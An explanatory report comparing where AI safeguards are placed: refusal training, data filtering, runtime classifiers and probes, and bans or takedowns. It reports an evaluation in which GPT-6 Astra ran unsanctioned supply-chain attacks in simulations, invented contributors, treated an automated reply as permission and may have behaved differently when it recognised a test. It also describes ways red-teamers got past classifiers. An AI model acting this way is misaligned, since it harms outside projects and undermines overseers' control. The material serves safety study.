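# Where AI safeguards should sit: in the model, in runtime classifiers or in action after the fact

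## What are AI safeguards, and where can they be placed?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Examples include training a chatbot to decline requests for bomb-making instructions, using a filter to block the answer, and closing the account of the person who asked. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, uses a narrower definition. The definition covers only the technical steps that developers take to prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. This excludes reports to the police and websites' removal of harmful files, which both matter to where safeguards should sit.

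This report concerns AI systems built on large language models, which produce text and computer code and increasingly carry out whole tasks. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical values adjusted during training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and run the models on computers they control. Users send requests over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API). Every request and answer passes through those computers, so the company can intervene at several points.

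### One request, six chances to stop it

A user may paste in source code and ask the model to find a security flaw in it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses almost the same request as its example of an ambiguous one. The user may want to fix their own code or break into someone else's system, and the wording is the same either way. Knowledge or ability that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual use. Finding flaws is dual use because someone has to find a flaw before they can patch or exploit it.

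The earliest place for a safeguard is in training, when a developer can remove detailed attack methods from the data so that the model never learns them. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by leading AI companies, gives two reasons why this has limited effect. Removing all dual-use material would make the model much worse at legitimate work, and a model can piece together a dangerous ability from harmless sources, as when it learns how code breaks by learning to repair it.

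So developers also train how the model responds. They first train it to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals. Then people, or another AI model following written principles, compare pairs of answers, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. For the request about the flaw, security experts might compare an answer that details an attack with one that explains the weakness and how to fix it. The result is a trained disposition, a tendency stored in the model's weights. When asked about the flaw, the model will probably describe it and suggest a fix, but decline to write a program that breaks in.

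Users can sometimes get past a system's safeguards with a prompting method called a jailbreak. They may reword the request, set it in a story or break it into steps. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question.

The second chance is a check on the request as it arrives. A runtime classifier is a separate detector, often a language model itself, that reads requests, answers or the main model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) and can block a request or answer. If its score passes a set threshold, the host can refuse the request or use a fallback, passing the request to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists both responses.

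For the flaw request, though, a classifier at this point has little information to judge by. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes malicious intent in this field as very hard to detect. Judging it often requires knowing who is asking, what the target is and whether the help would get an attacker past a real obstacle. If the classifier blocks the programmer who only wanted to repair the code, that is a false positive, meaning a harmless request or item that a safeguard blocks or removes.

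The third chance is to check the answer, which is better evidence than the request. An explanation of a coding error looks different from a working attack program, whatever the request said. The classifier can read the answer while the model is still producing it and cut it off partway. An attacker may still get past both kinds of check by dividing the job into harmless-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts.

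The fourth chance is to review the logs, which can expose that attacker, though only after the answers have gone out. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a user who sends many queries in an hour about increasingly specific attack techniques. The pattern can look suspicious even if no single query trips a filter. For now, human reviewers are also better than automated ones at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow and have to read private conversations.

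If the review goes against the user, the fifth chance is a ban. OpenAI says its enforcement combines automated and human review and considers severity, repeat behaviour and legal requirements. In serious cases, a developer may go to the police. Companies that build their own products on a hosted model can also act against users. Anthropic's help page for these companies advises them to warn, slow down or suspend customers who keep breaking the rules. They can also send Anthropic customer identifiers in scrambled form, which helps it trace violations more precisely while protecting customers' privacy.

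By now the user may have written an attack program and posted it online. The sixth chance is a takedown, the removal of published content after a complaint or a finding that it breaks a rule. The website decides whether to remove the program, and the AI developer usually has no say. Anyone who downloaded the program before the takedown still has it.

### The three placements

AI safeguards fall into three groups, depending on when they take effect. Developers can build safeguards into the model through training. Runtime classifiers check the request and the answer. After-the-fact measures include log review, bans, takedowns, police referrals and model recalls, in which a developer withdraws a whole model from use.

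| | Trained disposition | Runtime classifier | After-the-fact measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The developer, until someone else has the weights | Whoever hosts the model | The host for logs and bans; websites, police and courts for the rest |
| When it acts | While the model composes its answer | Before or during the answer | Once the use has occurred |
| Evidence available | The conversation | The request, the answer, the activations, sometimes the user's history | The pattern of use over time, sometimes the harm itself |
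| Speed of change | Slow: more training, then new tests | Fast: a new threshold or a retrained detector | Fast for one account, slow where people must review many |
| Can anyone undo its effect? | The developer can retrain the model; so can anyone who holds the weights | The host can lift a block, but the user has lost time | The host can restore an account, but cannot take back help already given |

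A classifier can be changed faster than a trained disposition because it sits outside the weights, where the host can adjust it without altering the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on its top model by about 85%. Changing a trained disposition means altering the model, which risks side effects. For example, developers who train against new jailbreaks can end up with a model that refuses ordinary medical questions.

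The last row of the table shows two kinds of loss. When a classifier wrongly blocks the programmer, the programmer loses an answer and perhaps an afternoon's work, and the host can correct the mistake. When a ban comes too late, the attacker already knows about the flaw. A ban can prevent the next attack, and the prospect of one may deter people, but neither can undo what the attacker has learned. Courts have weighed a similar choice for centuries in cases about prior restraint, which means official orders or systems that forbid expression before it occurs.

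Other classifications cut the field differently. The Frontier Model Forum sorts what it calls mitigations into five classes by function:

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge or ability out of the model, for instance by filtering the training data.
- Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse or to answer safely.
- Detection and intervention covers classifiers, human review and the responses to what they find, from a blocked answer to a call to the police.
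- Access control decides who may use a model, which abilities they get and what the model may connect to.
- Supporting ecosystem measures help outsiders defend themselves, for instance through shared warnings about new threats.

Capability limitation and behavioural alignment are both placed in the model. Detection and intervention covers runtime classifiers and action after the fact, since it includes the classifier that blocks an answer and the reviewer who reads one the next day. Grouping these together is reasonable for the Forum's purposes, because the same alert can trigger either, but it obscures the difference between preventing an answer and responding to one already given.

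Access control does not quite fit any of the three placements. Its main use in the flaw case would be trusted access, which means weaker restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. A verified security researcher could ask the question without triggering the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people can fake credentials and that small organisations may lack the staff to get through the vetting.

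The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) adds a second way of sorting safeguards, into model-level, system-level and societal-level. System-level safeguards change the model's surroundings but not its weights. Societal-level safeguards lie outside the AI system, such as the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts technical safeguards by stage: building the model, running it, and tracking what models and their output do in the world. The last group is mostly tools such as watermarks, which help people recognise AI-made content. Account bans fall under running the model.

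The large developers place safeguards at several points at once. According to the Frontier Model Forum, every member company's safety framework names both refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers. Anthropic describes a single safeguards team that influences training, enforces policy in real time and looks for new kinds of misuse.

### Why open-weight models are different

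All of this assumes that the request goes to a computer the host controls. That may not be true of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama models, because the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download them, run the model on a private machine and alter it.

Suppose the same user downloads such a model and asks it about the flaw. Nothing reaches the developer, so there is no request for a classifier to check, no log to review and no account to close. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user can leave it switched off. The remaining safeguard is the model's trained disposition, which the user can also alter through fine-tuning, meaning further training on a chosen set of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically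 to disable safeguards.

The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* makes much the same case. It describes monitoring, vetted access and rapid fixes for weaknesses as largely infeasible once weights are public. Model-level safeguards also become much harder to maintain, partly because attackers can study all of the model's inner workings.

Recalling an open-weight model works little better. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove it, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual users. Determined users can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it, whereas the host of a closed model can update it for every user at once. If a closed model's weights were stolen, its developer would have similarly little control over the stolen copies.

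A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can still filter requests with runtime classifiers and ban customers. But only the company running the service has that control, and a customer who dislikes its rules can switch to another service or run the model on a private machine. The model's maker has most of its influence before public release, when it can filter the training data, give outside auditors full access, or release the model to small groups first and see what goes wrong.

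Open models also have advantages. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and outside researchers can examine the model directly, which they can rarely do with a hosted model.

### Four tests for comparing safeguards

A safeguard that stops every attacker might still be bad if it also stops most honest users or nobody outside the company can tell whether it works. Comparing the placements therefore requires four tests.

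Robustness is how well a safeguard works when someone is trying to defeat it. The usual way to measure it is red-teaming, in which people make authorised attempts to get past a safeguard so that the developer can improve it. In the flaw case, a safeguard is more robust if an attacker needs more skill, time and money to get a working attack program out of the system.

The burden on legitimate use is the extent to which a safeguard hinders people with harmless purposes. False positives are the most obvious example, but slower answers, higher computing bills and having to prove one's identity also count. OpenAI concedes that restrictions in cybersecurity have "historically created friction for good-faith work".

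Auditability is how well an outsider can find out what a safeguard does and how often it errs. For example, a regulator might want to know what share of blocked security questions came from people repairing their own code. Whether the regulator can find out depends heavily on the company. Bengio and colleagues report that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

Contestability is the extent to which a person affected by a decision learns of it, gets reasons for it and can have it reversed. A programmer's ban is somewhat contestable if they receive a notice and a working appeal form, but not at all if their account simply stops working.

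A safeguard can gain robustness by making its decisions harder to contest. The Frontier Model Forum lists a technique called tar pitting, which it marks as experimental or merely proposed. When the system detects a suspicious user, it secretly slows its answers or makes them subtly worse instead of refusing. This may help robustness, because an attacker who is openly refused knows to try something else, and the Forum warns that outright refusals may make misuse less visible. But a user who is wrongly suspected cannot contest the decision, because it is hidden. If the system has misjudged the programmer who wanted to repair the code, the programmer gets a bad answer, has no reason to suspect a safeguard, and may release the software with the flaw still in it.

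## How well do safeguards trained into a model hold up?

Developers can build a safeguard into a model's weights by training the model to respond safely to dangerous requests, or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data so that it never learns the subject. With the first method, the model may know how to write an attack program but usually decline to do it, whereas the second should leave it unable to write one.

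### How a refusal gets into the weights

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, supplies most of the model's knowledge. It doesn't teach the model to refuse any request, so a model that has only been pretrained may well answer a request for bomb-making instructions.

Developers teach refusal in post-training. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers and refusals. It makes many small adjustments to the weights so that those examples become more likely. The model learns a general pattern rather than a list of forbidden questions, so it can refuse requests that no example covered, but it also misjudges some requests.

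In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers a request several times, a scoring system grades the answers, and training adjusts the weights to favour the answers that scored well. The Frontier Model Forum describes growing use of AI graders that apply a written policy, because they can grade far more answers than people can.

OpenAI's o1 and o3 models also went through deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the policy before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI makes the training examples. Researchers attach the relevant part of the policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and use a second model to filter out unsafe answers. Then they remove the policy from the requests in the remaining examples and train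 on those. The model has to reproduce reasoning that refers to the policy without seeing it in the request, so it gradually learns what the policy contains.

Even after this training, o3's refusals depended heavily on wording. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compare two requests for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks, from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opened by asking how to light the material. The model had learned to judge what the user seemed to want, and a user with bad intentions can choose words that hide them.

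### From refusing to answering the safe part

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its new method, safe completion, trains the model to consider whether its answer would be dangerous and to give less weight to the user's motives. The model learns three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests in full. If a subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

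During reinforcement learning, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score, *s*, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe violation. The helpfulness score, *h*, is high if the answer does what the user asked or offers a good alternative. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores illustrate the case of the user who pastes in code and asks about a security flaw. A working attack program might be very helpful (*h* = 1) but severely violate the policy (*s* = 0), so multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe (*s* = 1) but hardly any use (*h* = 0.1), so its reward is 0.1. An explanation of the flaw and how to repair it might be both helpful (*h* = 0.8) and safe (*s* = 1), so its reward is 0.8 and training pushes the model towards it. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the attack program would get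 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, which is hardly a difference. Multiplying them prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse anything that sought or closely resembled instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, graders check whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves usually work, but it may not give targeted or highly actionable help. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even information that would otherwise be allowed.

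Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. They first compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, then compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways too. In the first comparison, safe completion made answers to dual-use requests safer but made little difference to safety on harmless or openly malicious requests. Across the experiments, models trained with safe completion were more helpful, and their remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

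This is good evidence that safe completion handles ambiguous requests better than refusal training. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because a sample of everyday traffic contains fewer skilled attempts than red-teaming would produce. The researchers also measured helpfulness only on answers their graders had judged safe. The reward depends on one prompt and one final answer, so it does not directly train the model to notice someone collecting harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations.

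According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, a growing body of work also supplements refusals with explanations and safer alternatives, because safety built around refusing can be "shallow and brittle".

### Leaving the knowledge out

A model that gives only the safe part of an answer still contains the information it leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that current safety training changes surface behaviour but not underlying capabilities. Anyone who has a model's published weights can cheaply remove its refusal training. This is the main argument for filtering the training data, because users can't extract information that the model never learned.

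*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of this idea. Researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford wanted to keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons without making it worse at anything else. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the data for one model and filtered versions for the others.

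The filter started with a list of suspicious terms that another language model had compiled from biology papers. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a less strict version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

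O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about facts that experts consider related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. So they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall.

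The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. The researchers trained them further on the kind of biology text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted this training more than ten times better than models protected by existing post-training methods. But the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a well-funded group could run a much larger one.

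The filter was much less useful when the model could look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models then did well, because they could still read and understand biology. An agent that can search the web may find such passages without anyone's help. The researchers point out that a person who can search for the passage could also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when one document contains the whole answer, but less so when the user needs help understanding the document or combining it with several others.

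Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, did better here. Models trained with it often failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

A company that hosts its own model could even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep sensitive reference material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. The model could then help a vaccine researcher with questions that it would lack the knowledge to answer for an anonymous user.

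The experiment has limits. The models were small, and the researchers stopped improving them once the unfiltered one answered half of the original test's questions correctly. The test measures recall of facts, but making a weapon also takes practical skills. Still, *Deep Ignorance* shows that a filter can remove most of a small model's specialist knowledge with little effect on the rest.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a filter on a much larger model

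Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has tried something similar on a model people use. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is a version of the company's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. For the open-weight release, it removed that material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

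Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In its in-house test, the model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual defences switched on. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, and a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

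The filter therefore had a small effect. The new post-training raised the score by 47.7 percentage points over K3 with the filter and would have raised it by 57.2 points without it, so the filter removed about a sixth of the gain. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, but an attacker can move on to another flaw when it does.

Filtering probably did so much more in *Deep Ignorance* partly because it began earlier. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the first day of training, whereas Moonshot cut material from later stages and built on a model that already had some hacking ability. The subject probably matters too. The biology test asks for specialist facts, and a model that has never read them has to guess. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. The published scores can't separate these explanations. Separating them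 would require training a large coding model from scratch without the security material, which would be expensive.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing it with what is already available. According to Maier, the company holds that open weights shouldn't push the limits of hacking ability, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders benefit, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The point about defenders is strong, but the comparison with closed models is weaker because those models usually come with runtime classifiers and accounts that the host can close. An attacker may find a slightly weaker model without those controls more useful than a stronger one with them.

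Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at other developers' statements about data filtering and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had removed or how well the filtering had worked.

### A release that nobody can reverse

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on its own apps and API on October 23, 2026, and promised to release the weights by November 4. Moonshot therefore had at most twelve days when it could still change the model for every user.

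Testing before release matters much more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because nobody can recall published weights. The open model's safeguards also have to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, since attackers can keep working on the same copy for years.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 in an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency. When the testers asked K3 to develop exploits and carry out offensive operations, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Its limited ability provided some protection. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But K3.1 Pro is far better at exploiting flaws, so that protection has shrunk.

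Developers of open-weight models should therefore rely on refusals less than developers of hosted models do. Filtering training data is a better use of effort where it works, as it did for biology facts in *Deep Ignorance*. Where filtering removes only a sixth of the new ability, the developer has to decide before release whether the rest poses an acceptable risk.

### When the model itself is acting

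In all of these cases, the danger comes from a user who wants something harmful. An AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, can also do harm that nobody asked for. Training then has to shape how the model does legitimate tasks, as well as which tasks it accepts.

AISI tested how well trained-in safeguards hold up in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, and published the results in September 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* shows why it had good reason to run the test, describing an earlier evaluation in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the test, AISI gave the model a difficult cybersecurity challenge and watched for supply-chain attacks on outsiders, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target depends on.

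Other language models simulated every tool and website, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that these classifiers are meant to block such conduct, and that AISI wanted to see what the model would attempt without them. The results therefore show how the trained model tends to behave on its own, not how well the full set of safeguards around the public product works.

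UK AISI tested three models in simulations where they could carry out supply-chain attacks. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 6.3% (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The older GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI gave it fewer tests. In a typical run, Astra chose an outside open-source project, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code. Sometimes it submitted harmless improvements first to build trust. In some runs, it argued with reviewers who had spotted the malicious code.

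*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's technical report, found that Astra often considered whether the target was within the limits of its task and then attacked anyway. Astra also often asked for permission, but the only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this message as a yes, even after noting that no human had written it. A developer would want an agent to ask before doing something drastic, but asking is little use if the agent accepts an automated reply as consent.

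Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios most likely to lead to an attack, AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). This suggests that many of the attacks came from Astra exploiting vague limits, which companies can fix by writing better instructions. But the remaining four attacks happened after AISI had spelled the limits out.

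Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. AISI accepts that this could explain some of the attacks but remains concerned, because a model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation could mistake a real situation for one.

In OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but AISI found that Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings can be right, because a model can become safer on average but more dangerous in one kind of situation, and AISI deliberately built a situation that tempts a model to cheat. AISI's result is more relevant to a company about to let an agent work on hard security problems.

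AISI concludes that defences beyond the model's training are "increasingly critical". It names monitoring and sandboxing (running an agent in a sealed-off environment where it can reach only what it needs).

### Where training is the right tool

The model is the best of the three placements for judgements that depend on context, because it can use the whole conversation and choose from a wide range of answers, including an explanation that leaves out one dangerous step. A classifier can mostly only allow or block an answer. Safe completion serves the programmer asking about a security flaw better than a block if it gives them a clear explanation and a repair.

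Safeguards trained into a model also add little computation when it runs. The host doesn't need a second model to read every request, although a model that reasons about policy does use some extra computing time. Filtering the training data adds a little computation during training and none afterwards.

Trained safeguards are also part of the model's weights, so a company that downloads a model and uses it honestly gets them without installing anything. Some survive further training better than others. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own work, the filtered models still lacked the dangerous biology knowledge. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the new text had nothing to do with weapons.

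Training's greatest weakness is that it only changes probabilities. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of wrongly answering a dangerous request on each independent try. Somebody who tries 100 times then has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). Testing can't rule such failures out. In a September update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

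Mistakes also take a long time to correct. When OpenAI decided that its models were refusing too bluntly, it had to rewrite the policy, produce new training examples, change the reward and test the resulting model.

Finally, developers can't always control what a change to the weights will do. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filtered models by training them on documents containing false facts about dangerous biology. The models often scored higher on the weapons-related test, perhaps because the documents had made them more familiar with the subject. Even when a change works as planned, it applies to everyone who uses the model, so a hospital laboratory and an anonymous account get the same weights unless the developer trains a separate model for one of them.

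## How well do runtime classifiers hold up?

A runtime classifier doesn't have to answer the user, so a developer can train it only to recognise dangerous exchanges. Anthropic has described in detail how it builds its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company published the first version in January 2025 and a redesign in January 2026.

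### Training a detector from written rules

Constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. In the chemical weapons examples from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the model may explain the properties of household chemicals but may not help purify restricted ones. The list of allowed topics matters because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might block all chemistry.

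Language models write the detector's training examples, so Anthropic doesn't need to collect real conversations about weapons. The researchers prompt a model that hasn't been trained to refuse to write requests in every category on both lists, and then answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and rewording the originals and applying known jailbreak techniques to them, and they have a model invent new attacks. They also add harmless text from outside contractors to train the detector to recognize ordinary use.

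The 2025 version used this material to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The user keeps any text that has already appeared, so the output classifier has to detect harmful answers early as well as accurately.

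If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a category to the constitution, generate fresh examples and retrain the detectors.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant appeared to succeed, but only because a software bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Protection therefore also depends on how quickly the system stops a flagged answer.

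The prototype refused too many requests to be practical, so the researchers built a version that refused far fewer and concentrated on chemical weapons. In automated tests, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with this version and 14% without it. This comparison is the clearest evidence that classifiers themselves stop attacks, because it separates their effect from that of the model's own training. The new version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

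Automated tests mostly cover attacks their designers have thought of. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it. Four teams shared $55,000 in rewards, and one of them passed all eight levels of the challenge with a single universal jailbreak.

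### Reading the answer together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general ways around the pair of classifiers that Anthropic found in later testing. An attacker could scatter fragments of a dangerous request through harmless material and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by replacing sensitive terms with innocent ones. The output classifier did not have access to the request, so it sometimes could not decode the answer.

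These tricks can make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker might therefore get past the classifiers but receive faulty instructions. The gap between the two results suggests that a cleverer trick could reduce accuracy less, so a developer shouldn't count on this protection.

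Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in small batches as the model produces it, each time alongside the request. This makes it easier to detect when the request has given an innocent term in the answer a second meaning.

To compare the designs, Anthropic counted what it calls high-risk vulnerabilities. These are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts against the old pair of detectors and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours to find on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

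The improvement required a larger model to read every answer, so the safeguard cost about 50% more to run than the old pair.

### A cheap check before the costly one

Most people who use Claude aren't asking about weapons, so running a strong classifier on everything wastes computing power. Anthropic next built a cascade, in which a smaller classifier screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and sent on roughly 10% of traffic.

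Only the second classifier can block anything, so the developer can make the first one oversensitive. A false alarm from the first uses a little extra computing but doesn't by itself deny a user an answer. However, if the first classifier misses an attack, the attack never reaches the second.

The cascade used less than a fifth as much computation as the single exchange classifier, partly because Anthropic had also moved to newer, more efficient models. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as before. No one in the bounty programme found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail.

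According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty therefore measured how well the system held up against its participants, some of whom were very good, but not against the best attackers available. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls this same two-stage system "production-grade", so that label doesn't mean experts can't break it.

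### A probe on the model's activations

The first classifier in the cascade used little compute each time it ran, but it still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's total because it ran on all traffic. Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, a very simple detector that uses numbers Claude has already computed.

As Claude processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of activations. The probe joins these lists together, multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

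*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant that shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes an estimated 50% probability that the exchange is harmful, and higher totals give higher probabilities. Training the probe means finding values of *w* and *b* that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

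At first, a single odd token could give the probe a high score and stop a harmless answer. Anthropic's researchers fixed this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens during training and using a running average once the probe was in operation.

The other problem was that each training label applies to a whole exchange. A dangerous answer may begin with an ordinary paragraph, and simple training would teach the probe to treat such paragraphs as partly suspicious. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the ordinary opening has little influence. It also heavily penalizes confident false alarms in harmless exchanges.

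The probe needs very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on a large model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A small Gemma model working as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost as good as the stronger of the two separate classifiers. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a drawback if biologists and chemists are among the users. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

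Anthropic also argues that the model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. The saved exchanges can't settle this, because the people who wrote them were trying to beat other detectors. New attacks on the finished system are better evidence.

In that system, the probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system takes a weighted average of their totals, before the sigmoid turns them into probabilities:

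final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe therefore counts for slightly more than the classifier, but a strong signal from either one can outweigh a weak contrary signal from the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe scores an exchange at 2, which suggests harm, and the classifier scores it at −1, which weakly suggests it is safe. The final score is (0.55 × 2) − (0.45 × 1) = 0.65, and the system blocks the exchange if that is above its limit.

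Anthropic tried the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% of all traffic for blocking. If the probe had blocked exchanges by itself at the same threshold, it would have refused about a hundred times as many.

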